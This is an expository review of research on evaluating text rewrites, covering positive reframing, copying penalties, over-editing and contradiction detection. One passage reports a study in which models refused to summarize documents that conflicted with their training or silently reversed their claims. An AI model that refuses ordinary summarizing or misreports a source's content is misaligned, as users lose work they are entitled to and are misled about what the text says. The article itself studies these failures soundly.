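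BERTScore is even harder to interpret. It gave the random rewrites 84.8 and the best model 89.6, so nearly all of the scale went unused. GPT-2 without pretraining also scored 89.6, although it produced text like "get some newspect me through today". Its BLEU score was only 0.66, compared with 10.1 for the controlled BART model, so its 89.6 may be a misprint.

The paper's other main conclusion is that models "still struggle to generate reasonable positive perspectives". The positivity ratings don't support this, because the controlled BART model scored 4.07 and the humans 3.82. The error analysis is better evidence for it.

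### The error analysis

Ziems and colleagues examined 100 random outputs of the controlled BART model. The table adds a 95% confidence interval to each of their percentages.

| Error | Share | 95% interval | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insubstantial edit | 26% | 18–35% | "I hate it" becomes "I don't like it" |
| Premise contradiction | 9% | 5–16% | A maths class that is "impossible to pass" becomes one that the writer can pass |
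| Self-contradiction | 6% | 3–12% | The writer dislikes opening up to people, but is glad to have "the courage to do it" |
| Hallucination | 2% | 1–7% | A tweet about nosebleeds in the bath becomes one that mentions a good night's sleep |

These are Wilson intervals. For a share p of n outputs, with z = 1.96, the limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For insubstantial edits, this gives 0.269 ± 0.085. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for rare errors, and would put the lower limit for hallucinations below zero.

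Insubstantial edits were clearly the most common of the four errors, but the order of the other three is uncertain. If contradictions and hallucinations were equally common and no output had both, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 2 would still occur by chance about 7% of the time.

The intervals reflect only the uncertainty from sampling 100 outputs, not mistakes or disagreements in the labelling, which may matter more. The paper says that "we" inspected the outputs but doesn't state how many people did so. It gives no measure of agreement between coders and defines the classes mainly through examples, so another team could use the same four class names and get quite different percentages.

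The paper also doesn't say whether an output could belong to more than one class. If none did, 43% of the outputs had at least one of the four errors. If the classes overlapped as much as possible, the figure was 26%. So between 57% and 74% of the outputs had none of these errors. The share with no errors at all may have been lower, because the researchers describe these as the four largest classes and don't list the others.

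There is no equivalent count for the human rewrites or for any other model, so it is impossible to say whether BART contradicted its sources more often than people did, or whether GPT-3 invented more than BART. A count for GPT-3 would have been especially useful, since the researchers rejected that model for failing to preserve meaning.

### Training for content preservation

Jia, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Positive Text Reframing under Multi-strategy Optimization*, used the same tweets and tried to improve BART and T5. They added two rewards to the usual training, one for positive sentiment and one for content preservation. The content term is

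L = Σ log p(yᵢˢ | y₁ˢ, …, yᵢ₋₁ˢ, x) × (BLEU(y′, y) − BLEU(yˢ, y))

Here x is the source, y is the human rewrite, y′ is the model's output when it always takes the most probable token, and yˢ is an output sampled from the model's probabilities. If the sampled output overlaps more with the human rewrite than y′ does, the bracket is negative, and minimizing L makes the sampled output more likely.

Despite its name, this reward compares the model's output with the human rewrite, not with the source. Human rewrites scored only 3.80 for meaning in the 2022 ratings, so they are a questionable target for a model that should preserve content.

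Jia and colleagues also generated several candidates for each tweet and picked the one with the highest product of three scores:

- how well it follows the requested strategy, according to a classifier
- how similar it is to the source, measured by BLEU
- how fluent it is, according to GPT-2

In the controlled setting, their best version of BART scored 4.42 for meaning, compared with 4.23 for the 2022 model. Positivity barely changed, from 4.07 to 4.10, and fluency rose from 4.27 to 4.54. T5 improved from 4.13 to 4.38 for meaning and from 3.89 to 4.22 for positivity.

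The comparison is weaker than it looks because Jia and colleagues probably copied the old scores from 2022 and had new raters score only the new outputs. All three scores for the older BART and two of the three for T5 are identical to those published in 2022, and the third T5 score differs by 0.02. An increase of 0.19 could come from more generous raters or an easier set of 50 tweets. The instructions to raters were also lenient, since a rewrite with a "slight inconsistency or contradiction" could get 3 out of 5.

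Re-ranking seems to have helped more than the content reward. For the controlled BART model, BLEU fell from 11.4 to 10.9 without the reward and to 9.4 without re-ranking. Nobody rated how well these reduced versions preserved meaning, so it's unclear whether either step made the rewrites more faithful.

Individual outputs could still be badly wrong. One tweet complained of being too stressed to fall asleep, and the improved BART's optimistic version was "I'm going to have to stay up all night tonight".

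A second measure in the same paper supports the suspicion that the 2022 BART copied too much. Jia and colleagues trained a classifier to judge whether one sentence is a positive reframe of another. Its negative examples included tweets paired with themselves, so it learned to reject copies. Human rewrites scored an average of 96 out of 100, while the controlled BART model from 2022 scored only 69.5 and the new version scored 94.

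### Later results with prompted models

In 2022, the researchers concluded that training on the pairs might be the most viable way to get reliable reframes. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023), Ziems and a largely different group of colleagues tested newer models that received an instruction but no examples. A nurse in clinical behavioural health rated the reframes from 1 to 5 without knowing which system had written each one.

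| System | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 (a version of GPT-3) | 4.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.3 |
| Human | 4.2 |
| GPT-4 | 4.1 |
| T5 trained on the pairs | 4.1 |
| text-ada-001 (the smallest GPT-3 model tested) | 1.8 |

Of these models, only the smallest was significantly less faithful than the humans. The larger prompted models did about as well as the trained T5, so the 2022 advice no longer held. But the evidence is thin because it comes from a single rater. "Faithfulness" covered consistency with the task definition as well as with the source, so a reframe could lose marks for being too negative.

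Two of the researchers separately ranked model rewrites against human ones, and counted a win for the model only if both preferred its rewrite. GPT-3.5 won 56% of the time and GPT-4 won 39%. The newer model was no better at this task, at least with the prompts they used.

Jia and colleagues judged GPT-3.5 less favorably, finding that it wrote longer text and was more prone to hallucination, but they based this on examples and gave no count. In one example, the writer says it has been the longest week of their life, and GPT-3.5 rewrites this as a week "full of new experiences and opportunities".

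Other studies rely on similarity to a human rewrite, which makes their results hard to interpret. Qi, Lee and colleagues tested models on 1,000 examples from PatternReframe, a different dataset that pairs each unhelpful thought with a human reframe (*Does "Reasoning" with Large Language Models Improve Recognizing, Generating and Reframing Unhelpful Thoughts?*, 2025). GPT-3.5, an older model, scored 0.287 on ROUGE, while o1, a model trained to reason before it answers, scored 0.126. The best score, 0.307, came from a method that samples several lines of reasoning from GPT-3.5 and picks the most consistent answer.

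o1's low score is weak evidence that its reframes were worse, because no human rated their meaning. A thought has many good reframes, and o1 may have chosen different words from the human. The 2023 evaluation had already found that BLEU, BERTScore and a similar metric gave uninterpretable scores on its writing tasks, including positive reframing. Qi and colleagues took the result as evidence that adding a reasoning method to an older model works better than using a model trained to reason.

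The same problem affects *Change My Frame* (Martínez Peguero and Watanabe, 2024), which attempts to extend reframing beyond positive rewrites. Its 32,306 pairs come from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Each pair consists of a post and a reply that the poster credited with changing their view. BART trained on part of this data reached a BERTScore of at most 85.3, close to the score of random rewrites in the 2022 study.

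Low scores are unsurprising here, since two people can argue for the same change of view in different words. The data also fit the task poorly. Martínez Peguero and Watanabe define reframing as a change of perspective that doesn't contradict the original, but a reply can change someone's mind by showing that the post was wrong.

### Reframing for mental health and feedback

Work on mental health often uses a looser standard than the 2022 study. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies how people explain events, using a new dataset of 42,000 events and explanations. The motivation is that blaming yourself for every setback increases the risk of depression. Its example of a good reframe turns "This failure proves I'm worthless" into "This was a tough situation, not a reflection of my abilities". The rewrite keeps the event but denies the conclusion the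 writer drew from it.

Under the 2022 rule, this would be a premise contradiction, like telling someone they can pass an "impossible" maths class. But in therapy, it may be the change the person needs. The error rate for contradictions therefore depends on whether the premise includes the writer's interpretation or only the events.

Zhou and colleagues agree that BLEU and ROUGE are unsuitable for reframing. They use an LLM judge to score the shift in explanation, whether the rewrite catastrophizes the event, coherence, and constructive coping. They do not score faithfulness to the source separately, so a helpful rewrite that gets a detail wrong might still score well.

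The approach has also spread to criticism of other people's work. *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary* (2025) describes using language models to put critical feedback in positive terms so that recipients find it easier to accept. The loose standard would be risky here, because someone revising a paper has to know what the reviewer thought was wrong with it.

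In *Rewriting the Self*, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026) asked writers to judge rewrites of their own stories, whereas most of these studies use other judges. In summer 2024, twenty-eight people, nearly all of them graduate students, wrote about a recent stressful experience. GPT-4o then rewrote each story in the first person, with instructions to make it more constructive and keep the writer's style.

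The rewrites reduced negative emotions by an average of 0.61 points on a five-point scale. But participants' ratings of how well the text represented their current self fell by 1.29 points, and their sense of ownership fell by 1.93. Ratings of how well the text matched the person they wanted to be rose by 0.61.

These figures don't measure meaning preservation directly. People naturally feel less ownership of text rewritten by a model, however accurate the rewrite is, and a positive reframe is supposed to differ from how the writer currently feels. There was also no comparison with human rewrites.

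The participants' comments are more informative. One corrected a passage about a five-hour meeting and explained that the model had "interpreted some stuff that I wrote wrongly". Another had described the obstacles on the way and her worry "right up to the very last moment". She complained that the rewrite reduced this to a happy ending and "smoothed over all the jagged parts I wanted to keep". An outside rater checking only for contradictions might have found nothing wrong with that rewrite.

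## Insubstantial edits

Whether an edit is insubstantial depends on what the user asked for. Ziems and colleagues counted changing "I hate it" to "I don't like it" as an error. The edit fails as a positive reframe because the writer's outlook is still negative. It would be a good answer to a request for a milder version of the same complaint, but it would change too much for a grammar check, since "I hate it" contains no mistake.

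This edit weakens the complaint without reframing it. It loses some of the original meaning, because people dislike many things that they don't hate.

Ziems and colleagues found these edits mainly when the model used the neutralizing strategy. Their instructions define that strategy as replacing a negative word with a neutral one, such as changing "terrible day" to "long day". A model that swaps one word is roughly following this definition, so some of the 26% of outputs in this class may be due more to the strategy than to the model.

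Verbatim copying is easier to detect. *Simplify-This* (Cohen, Bul et al., 2026) counts the outputs that are identical to the source, although this misses outputs that differ only by a moved comma. A copy can also be the right answer. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026) tests models on grammar correction, and one of its prompts tells the model to return the sentence unchanged if it has no errors. Similarly, changing "she go to work" to "she goes to work" adds only two letters but fully corrects the sentence.

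### Why models change too little

Because copying is the safest way to preserve meaning, a model that aims only for the same meaning tends to copy. Thompson and Post (2020), in *Paraphrase Generation as Zero-Shot Multilingual Translation*, used a translation model covering 39 languages to "translate" English into English. With the usual method of picking a likely output, it mostly returned the source or something very close to it. To get a paraphrase, they looked for the output ŷ that maximizes

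p(y | M(x)) − α S(x, y)

Here x is the source, M(x) is its meaning, and p is the probability of expressing that meaning as y. S measures how much wording x and y share, and α sets how strongly the method pushes the output away from the source.

The method lowers the log-probability of any token that would complete a run of n words copied from the source, for n from 1 to 4. The penalty is αn⁴, so it is 256 times as large for a four-word run as for a single word. When Thompson and Post penalized all lengths equally, the model tended to avoid every word in the source, and its output became disfluent.

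One test sentence contains the clause "developments in terms of turnover, employment, warehousing and prices are recorded". With the lowest of three penalties, the model dropped a "the" and changed "warehousing" to "storage", which are insubstantial edits if the user wanted a paraphrase. With the middle penalty, it wrote "it records developments", adding a subject that the source doesn't have. With the highest, it changed "are recorded" to "were recorded", which turns a regular practice into a past event.

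The further a rewrite moves from the source's wording, the more likely it is to lose some of the meaning, a trade-off between fidelity and divergence. Raters' scores for meaning and grammar both fell as the penalty rose. But a better method can keep more of the meaning at the same distance. With the middle penalty, the outputs scored 87.5 out of 100 for meaning, compared with 81.0 for a paraphraser that had learned from 50 million synthetic pairs and shared as many words with the source.

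Training data also encourages copying, because human paraphrases often reuse the source's words. *SMCLM* (Perełkiewicz, Dadas and Poświata, 2025) tested a baseline that returns every source unchanged, using pairs of Quora questions that annotators had marked as paraphrases. The copies scored 36.5 out of 100 on BLEU, while paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, scored 8.2. A model trained to imitate such pairs learns to keep much of the wording.

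The copies also scored higher on BERTScore, by 88.5 to 82.7, although they contained no paraphrasing. On a set of news sentences, GPT-4o-mini scored higher than the copies, by 88.8 to 88.0. ChatGPT had written the reference paraphrases for that set, so they may have resembled GPT-4o-mini's style.

Exact duplicates in the training data probably matter less. When Cohen and colleagues cleaned WikiLarge, a standard collection of sentences and their simplifications, they found only 1,214 near-identical pairs among 296,402 (0.4%).

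### ParaScore and other penalties for copying

*On the Evaluation Metrics for Paraphrase Generation* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) proposes ParaScore, which combines similarity in meaning with a penalty for wording that is too close to the source. ParaScore measures distance in wording by normalized edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text.

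They compared pairs of rewrites that were about equally close to the source in meaning but differed in wording, to see how much distance people want. If at least one of the two was within 0.35 of the source, people tended to prefer the more distant one (a correlation of 0.64 for tweets). If both were further away, extra distance made almost no difference (0.02). The 0.64 comes from only 192 pairs, on which BERTScore tended to be higher for the rewrite that people liked less (a correlation of −0.42).

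The formula is

ParaScore = max(Sim(X, C), Sim(R, C)) + ω · DS(X, C)

where X is the source, C is the rewrite, R is a human reference, Sim is BERTScore, and ω is a weight. If d is the distance between X and C, and γ is the threshold of 0.35, the divergence term DS is

- d × (γ + 1)/γ − 1, if d is at most γ
- γ, if d is greater than γ

An exact copy has d = 0, so its divergence term is −1. At d = 0.1, the term is 0.1 × 1.35/0.35 − 1, or about −0.61. The term reaches 0.35 at the threshold and stays there, so a model gains nothing by moving further from the source.

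The table applies the formula to rewrites of "NLP is a potential research field" (NLP is natural language processing). The second and third rewrites and their distances come from Shen and colleagues. The last rewrite, the similarities and the weight of 0.2 are made up for illustration.

| Rewrite | Distance | Divergence term | Similarity | ParaScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0 | −1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
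| "NLP is a promising research field" | 0.21 | −0.19 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| "NLP is a promising study area" | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| "NLP is a declining study area" | Over 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Similarity alone would rank the copy first and the true paraphrase third. ParaScore ranks the paraphrase first and the copy last, which fits the human ratings of 0.4 out of 1 for the second rewrite and 1.0 for the third.

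The divergence term doesn't account for changes in meaning. In the last row, "declining" reverses the claim, but the rewrite gets the same credit for distance as the good paraphrase, and only a low similarity score could lower its rank. With these settings, any rewrite beyond the threshold beats an exact copy if its similarity is above 1 − 1.35ω, or 0.73. That may suit a paraphrasing contest, but for a contract, the exact copy would be better.

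The formula can also miss insubstantial edits. Turning "I hate it" into "I don't like it" takes eight single-character edits. Dividing by the 15 characters of the longer text gives a distance of 0.53, so the edit gets full credit for divergence even though it fails as a reframe. Changing a few letters in a short text produces a large distance, and edit distance doesn't account for what the user wanted.

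The penalty helps mainly when the outputs include copies. On Shen and colleagues' original tweet data, the reference-free version of ParaScore correlated with human ratings at 0.492, compared with 0.491 for BERTScore alone. They then added a fifth of the source sentences as if they were rewrites and gave each a human score of zero. BERTScore's correlation fell to 0.316, while ParaScore's was 0.496. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that adding copies is an artificial way to test for divergence.

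Other measures penalize copying in simpler ways:

- iBLEU takes the rewrite's BLEU overlap with a human reference and subtracts a fraction, often 0.3, of its overlap with the source.
- PINC, which David Chen and William Dolan proposed in 2011, starts at 1 and subtracts the share of the rewrite's words and short word sequences that also occur in the source. It doesn't measure meaning, so it needs a second score alongside it.
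- BERT-iBLEU subtracts the overlap with the source from 1, then takes a weighted harmonic mean of the result and BERTScore. An exact copy scores zero, because a harmonic mean is zero if either part is.

BERT-iBLEU reverses the result on the Quora questions, giving the copies 0 and GPT-4o-mini 86.2.

A penalty that applies only to exact copies is easy to avoid. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (2026) describes a system that generates five simplifications and picks the one with the highest score. Exact copies get −0.5, but the largest component of the score, with a weight of 0.40, is the share of source words that the candidate keeps. A candidate that changes one word avoids the penalty and gets nearly full credit for keeping source words, although it loses some credit for length because the system aims for 55% to 85% of the source's word count.

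### Whether current models edit too little or too much

Recent studies find both problems, depending on the task, the model and the prompt. These studies cover paraphrase, simplification and correction, so they don't show how often current models make insubstantial edits in positive reframing.

Language models show little sign of under-editing when they paraphrase. Perełkiewicz and colleagues measured the overlap between Quora questions and their paraphrases using BLEU, on which a copy scores 100. GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases scored 32, while those made by translating the questions into another language and back scored 88.

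Cohen and colleagues tested simplification with models of under a billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The prompts that scored best on LENS, an automatic quality score, often made these models return more than half of the sentences unchanged. Models trained on pairs of sentences made more real simplifications, and human raters preferred their outputs overall.

*A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (Im and Färber, 2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini's simplifications of 47 summaries had an average BLEU of 0.949 with their sources, where 1 is a copy, compared with 0.349 for versions edited by experts. The model's score is hard to believe, because it would mean that the model changed almost nothing. In one of the paper's examples, the model reworded nearly every phrase, turning a "computational lexicon" into a "computer-based dictionary".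 Readers in an earlier phase of the study also found the model's version easier to understand than the original in 73 of 92 comparisons, which would be odd if the two were almost identical.

Models can cut too much when they rewrite whole documents. *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification* (2025) tested two small open models on news articles. Without extra training, their deletion rates were 64.8% and 55.5%, compared with 47.4% for human simplifications. Training them to follow a chosen editing policy lowered both rates to about 43%.

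Grammar correction provides the clearest evidence of over-editing. Karpo and Chernodub tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1-Pro and four smaller models on essays by English learners and native-speaking students. With a plain instruction to fix the errors, the models' precision (the share of their edits that matched the human corrections) was often below 45%. Many of the other edits went beyond the task by swapping synonyms or polishing sentences that were already correct, though some readers might welcome those changes.

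When told to make minimal edits, the models made fewer unnecessary changes but left more real mistakes in the text. Precision rose, but recall, the share of the human corrections that the models also made, fell by 6 to 22 points. For Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, precision rose from 45% to 56% and recall fell from 47% to 28%.

The number of sentences in the prompt had a similar effect. Gemini 3.1-Pro left 34% of sentences untouched when it received them one at a time, and 51% when it received 120 at once. For Qwen3-8B, the share rose from 44% to 81%. Precision increased with batch size, while recall and an automatic fluency score fell. Karpo and Chernodub suggest that a longer prompt leaves the model less attention for each sentence, but they didn't test this explanation.

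Better prompts can reduce over-editing without extra training. With a tuned prompt and batches of 15 sentences, Gemini 3.1-Pro reached 82.3% precision on a separate test set, the same as the best model trained specifically for the task. Karpo and Chernodub ran each setup only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

Over-editing is worse when the source contains few errors. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) tested small open models on web text that needed little correction, and only 20% of Llama-3.1-8B's edits matched the human ones. Generating eight corrections of each sentence and keeping only the edits that appeared in all eight raised precision from 20% to 38%, but lowered recall from 62% to 33%. The theory behind this method is that a model fixes a real error the same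 way each time but varies its stylistic changes.

The problem also occurs outside grammar tests. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that models told to make minimal edits to essays shifted the meaning more than the writers' own revisions did.

A model can also edit the wrong passages. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026), in *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, gave models human translations to improve. Human editors had changed an average of 43% of the passages. The editors tended to revise translations that followed the original too literally, whereas the models tended to accept those and revise the idiomatic ones. Counting the changed passages would not reveal this, because a model could change as many as the editors did while rewriting good sentences and keeping clumsy ones.

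## Contradicting the source and self-contradiction

A rewrite contains a premise contradiction if its statements and those of the source cannot all be true together. The same test, applied to the rewrite alone, identifies a self-contradiction.

Two statements contradict each other only if they concern the same thing under the same conditions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, looked for contradictions in models' answers to questions about images, and counted a conflict only if the answer left it unresolved. By that rule, "The meeting is at two. Sorry, I mean three" would not count, because the second sentence corrects the first.

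Every self-contradictory rewrite also contradicts its source if the test is applied strictly, because a rewrite that cannot be true by itself cannot be true alongside its source. A checker can keep the two classes separate by first checking the rewrite for self-contradiction, and comparing it with the source only if it finds none. "I failed my driving test on Tuesday, and I'm proud that I have never failed one" then counts as a self-contradiction, although its second clause also conflicts with the source.

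Premise contradictions are more likely to mislead than self-contradictions, because readers need the source, not just the rewrite, to notice them. Ziems and colleagues, however, call self-contradictions the more concerning error.

When a paraphrase contradicts itself, the model has made an error only if it introduced the conflict, because the source may contradict itself too. If an invitation gives the date of a party as 5 June in one line and 6 June in another, a faithful paraphrase keeps both dates.

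### Exaggeration and concession

In the 2022 study's example of a premise contradiction, BART rewrote the tweet "Feel like crying, this math class is impossible to pass" as "This math class is hard, but I know I can pass it". If "impossible" is literal, the two cannot both be true. The rewrite would be false, for example, if the writer had already missed too much coursework to pass. But people often call a class impossible when they mean that it is very hard, and "hard" is then a fair rewording. The tweet doesn't show which the writer meant.

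Even if "impossible" is an exaggeration, the rewrite isn't faithful. It removes the urge to cry and adds that the writer knows she can pass. Nothing in the tweet suggests that she feels sure of this, so the addition would be invented content about her state of mind. It wouldn't contradict the tweet, because someone can find a class very hard and still feel sure of passing.

The example of a self-contradiction is more doubtful. The rewrite begins "I don't like opening up to people" and continues "but I'm glad I have the courage to do it". Both halves can be true, since it often takes courage to do something you dislike. The word "but" only marks the second half as surprising after the first. A real self-contradiction would be "I don't like opening up to people, but I enjoy it every time."

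The researchers may have noticed a clash in tone between reluctance and pride. The error analysis doesn't quote the original tweet, but if it said that the writer never confides in anyone, the rewrite would be a premise contradiction instead. Only six of the 100 outputs were in this class, so one wrong label would change its rate noticeably.

Treating a change of tone as a contradiction would also penalize good answers. Many positive reframes keep a complaint and add a consolation after "but", so they are supposed to change tone halfway through.

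### When the source states a distorted belief

In positive reframing, the source may state a belief the writer would be better off without. One of the study's examples is "since I failed this test, I must be too stupid for school". A rewrite that keeps this belief helps the writer little, but saying that the writer is clever enough for school contradicts the source.

Ziems and colleagues suggest a reframe that avoids the choice. It says "This wasn't the test score I hoped for", adds that everyone slips up, and leaves out the remark about stupidity. Both statements could be true of someone who really is too stupid for school, so they don't contradict the source. But leaving out the belief works only if the source contains something else to reframe, which "I'm too stupid for school" on its own does not.

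One solution is to separate the event from the writer's judgement of it, and allow rewrites to contradict only the judgement. The table applies this rule to four rewrites. The first and last pairs are invented examples.

| Source | Rewrite | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| "I failed this test, so I must be too stupid for school" | "I failed this test, but I'm clever enough for school" | Allowed |
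| "This math class is impossible to pass" | "I know I can pass it" | Depends on whether "impossible" is a judgement |
| "This was a bland dish" | "This was a tasty dish" | Allowed |
| "My boss ignored my email" | "My boss hasn't replied yet" | Depends on whether "ignored" is a judgement |

The rule gives a sensible result for the failed test, but it also allows the "tasty dish", the kind of reversal that positive reframing was meant to avoid. Limiting the rule to judgements about oneself would exclude the dish. But a model could still rewrite a nurse's "I'm too tired to drive safely" to say that she is fine to drive, even though her judgement may well be correct. The rule would have to apply only to distorted judgements, and a short text rarely shows whether a judgement is distorted.

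The study doesn't apply the distinction consistently. According to the study, the strategies should reconstruct harmful beliefs about oneself without distorting the writer's situation, which suggests that only the situation has to stay the same. But the study counts the maths rewrite as an error, even though "impossible to pass" is at least partly a judgement.

A rewrite can also present the belief as a belief: "I failed this test and felt too stupid for school, but one result can't prove that." This rejects the writer's reasoning without claiming that she is clever. A therapist reading it would still learn what she had thought.

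De Marneffe and colleagues' definition of contradiction also includes conflicts between reported opinions. They label it a contradiction if John thinks he is incompetent and his boss believes that John isn't being given a chance, although both reports can be true. This definition is useful for finding disagreements between people, but in reframing it would make "my teacher thinks I'm doing fine" a contradiction of "I'm too stupid for school", and adding encouragement would be almost impossible.

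Separating events from judgements therefore doesn't settle every case, but it still helps in counting errors. Changing an event is an error in almost any rewrite, whereas disputing a judgement is an error in a paraphrase but may be what the user wants from a reframe.

### How contradictions arise

De Marneffe and colleagues collected 131 contradictions from sources such as news reports and Wikipedia and sorted them by cause. The examples below are shortened.

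| Cause | First text | Second text | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | The explosion killed more than 50 civilians | Investigators have confirmed 28 deaths so far | 29% |
| Other wording | The commission said she did nothing wrong | The commission accuses her | 21% |
| Negation | Juries and not judges must impose a death sentence | Only judges can impose a death sentence | 18% |
| World knowledge | Microsoft's Israeli branch dates from 1989 | Microsoft dates from 1989 | 13% |
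| Antonyms | Capital punishment is a catalyst for crime | Capital punishment is a deterrent to crime | 9% |
| Verbs and modal words that affect whether something happened | The bombers had not managed to enter the embassy | The bombers entered the embassy | 7% |
| Sentence structure | Santer succeeded Delors | Delors succeeded Santer | 3% |

Even some of these are debatable. An explosion can kill more than 50 people while investigators have confirmed only 28 deaths so far.

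The shares would probably differ for rewrites. Numbers conflict often in the news because death tolls rise and later reports update earlier ones, whereas a rewrite has only one source. But a model can produce the same kinds of conflict in other ways:

- **Negation:** a simplifier shortens "had not managed to enter" and loses the "not".
- **Swapped entities:** a paraphraser moves Delors to the front of the sentence. "Delors preceded Santer" would be correct, but if the model keeps the verb "succeeded", it reverses the order of the two presidents.
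- **Changed quantities:** "sales rose from 20 to 30" becomes "sales rose by 30%", when the increase was 50%.
- **A copied clause with a conflicting addition:** the model keeps "I failed my driving test" and adds pride at never having failed one.

Subtler conflicts are harder to define. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates flawed conversations for testing LLM judges, tells a model to contradict itself by shifting a qualifier, so that a "primary factor" becomes "one of several factors". Both descriptions can be true, because the most important of several factors is still one of them. The change may mislead a reader about how much the factor matters, but it is not a contradiction.

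### Sources that conflict with a model's training

Some contradictions are systematic. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that models often alter claims that conflict with what they learned in training. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words per document. Both documents in a pair used the same template and presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study, but one claim was one that models generally accept and the other conflicted with it. The models only had to summarize each document.

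A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was faithful to about 99% of the documents it agreed with and 66.7% of those it didn't. This 32.3-percentage-point gap was the largest of any model under the plain prompt, but every model had one.

Only some of these failures were contradictions. On safety and social topics, Claude refused to summarize 46.6% of the conflicting documents and silently reversed the claim in only 1.3%. A version of Tulu-3 70B, an open model, reversed it in 46.9%. A refusal is annoying but obvious, whereas a reversed summary leaves the reader believing that the document said the opposite of what it did.

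Tulu-3's developers released versions from different stages of training, so Zahraei and colleagues could see when the problem appeared. After training on example responses, the 70B model was faithful to 90.9% of the conflicting documents on these topics and reversed 6.2%. Faithfulness fell to 36.3% after the next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response in a pair over the other.

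The researchers suggest that the preference data penalizes faithful summaries of harmful claims, and that the model generalizes from this to other false claims. But the gap still reached 20.2 points in a separate training run without safety data, so safety examples cannot fully explain it.

Asking a model to reason first often made it less faithful to the source. Llama-3.1-70B's faithfulness to conflicting documents fell from 69.6% to 54.3%. Claude's fell to 10.3%, often because it treated the document as a parody or a thought experiment. Claude was also faithful to only 42.4% of the documents it should have agreed with.

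These documents are unusual, since most texts that people want rewritten don't present falsehoods as the results of major studies. On subjective topics such as politics and moral questions, every model was faithful at least 86.6% of the time under the plain prompt. Still, the results matter to anyone who needs a faithful version of a text they think is wrong, such as a journalist summarizing a misleading campaign leaflet. A separate note that a claim is false would warn readers without changing what the leaflet says.

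### Detecting contradictions automatically

An NLI classifier can check for a premise contradiction by comparing the source with the rewrite, and for a self-contradiction by comparing each pair of sentences in the rewrite. A text of n sentences has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 190 for 20 sentences and 124,750 for 500.

Comparing sentences in pairs can miss a contradiction. "Anna is older than Ben", "Ben is older than Carl" and "Carl is older than Anna" cannot all be true, but any two of them can.

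Early contradiction detectors relied on hand-written rules. A system built by de Marneffe and colleagues in 2008 matched the words of two sentences, filtered out sentence pairs that seemed to describe different events, and looked for signs of contradiction, such as a negation in only one sentence. On a test set with 72 contradictions among 800 pairs, it found 19% of them, and only 23% of the pairs it flagged were contradictions. It found three of the five contradictions based on negation but none of the 12 based on other differences in wording.

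Their system reported false contradictions because differing details often describe different things. For example, it flagged a sentence about Nike's profit growing by 32% as contradicting one about a 12% increase in US orders. Modern classifiers don't follow such rules, but they still have to identify what each number refers to.

False alarms matter more when contradictions are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 rewrites contradict their sources, and a detector catches 80% of those but flags 5% of the others. It will flag 16 real contradictions and 49 rewrites that don't contradict their sources, so only about a quarter of its warnings will be correct.

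LLM judges label contradictions less accurately than more visible faults. Wang and colleagues compared five judges with human labels on 2,500 responses. The human labels confirmed 84% of the repetition flags from one judge, Hy3, but only 49% of its contradiction flags. Hy3 also missed 30% of the contradictions. The researchers had deliberately included many faulty responses, so an even smaller share of its flags would probably be correct on ordinary text.

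Detectors can also confuse the two kinds of contradiction. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on about 90,000 examples to sort errors into 11 classes, including one for contradicting the input and one for contradictions within the output. The model chose the right label for 83% of a test set that was half error-free, but it often confused these two classes. One likely reason is that the classes overlap. When a language model copies a clause from the source and adds another that conflicts with it, the added clause contradicts both the source and the rest of the rewrite.

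### The 2023 study of self-contradiction

Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, used self-contradiction to find false statements without looking anything up. If two statements contradict each other, at least one must be false. Their method had four steps:

1. A model writes an encyclopedia-style description of a person or thing.
2. For each sentence, software extracts a fact in three parts, such as "He", "was born" and "August 15, 1955".
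3. The model receives the preceding text and the first two parts of the fact, and writes a new sentence that supplies the third.
4. A model compares the two sentences, explains whether they contradict each other, and answers yes or no.

In a description of the computer scientist William T. Freeman, ChatGPT first wrote that he was born on August 15, 1955. When asked to fill the gap, it wrote that he was born in 1960. Both answers were wrong according to Wikipedia, which gives his birth year as 1957.

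The researchers generated 360 descriptions of 30 subjects and labelled the resulting pairs themselves. The share of sentences with at least one contradiction ranged from 15.7% for GPT-4 to 22.9% for Vicuna-13B, a small open model. ChatGPT's rate was 17.7%.

The second sentence in each pair never appeared in the description, so the method measures whether a model gives the same answer twice. The rates therefore don't mean that a sixth of GPT-4's sentences conflicted with the rest of its text. Mündler and colleagues acknowledge that they compared only sentences generated for the same position in a text, and left contradictions between different positions for future work.

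The rates also come from tests in which the models had to recall facts rather than read them in the prompt. In a second experiment, the researchers asked factual questions with and without passages retrieved from other texts. The passages lowered ChatGPT's rate of detected contradictions from 18.2% to 12.7%, and Llama 2 70B's from 38.0% to 21.5%. Many of the remaining contradictions occurred when the passages were irrelevant or lacked the answer, a problem that should be less common when the task is to reword a source.

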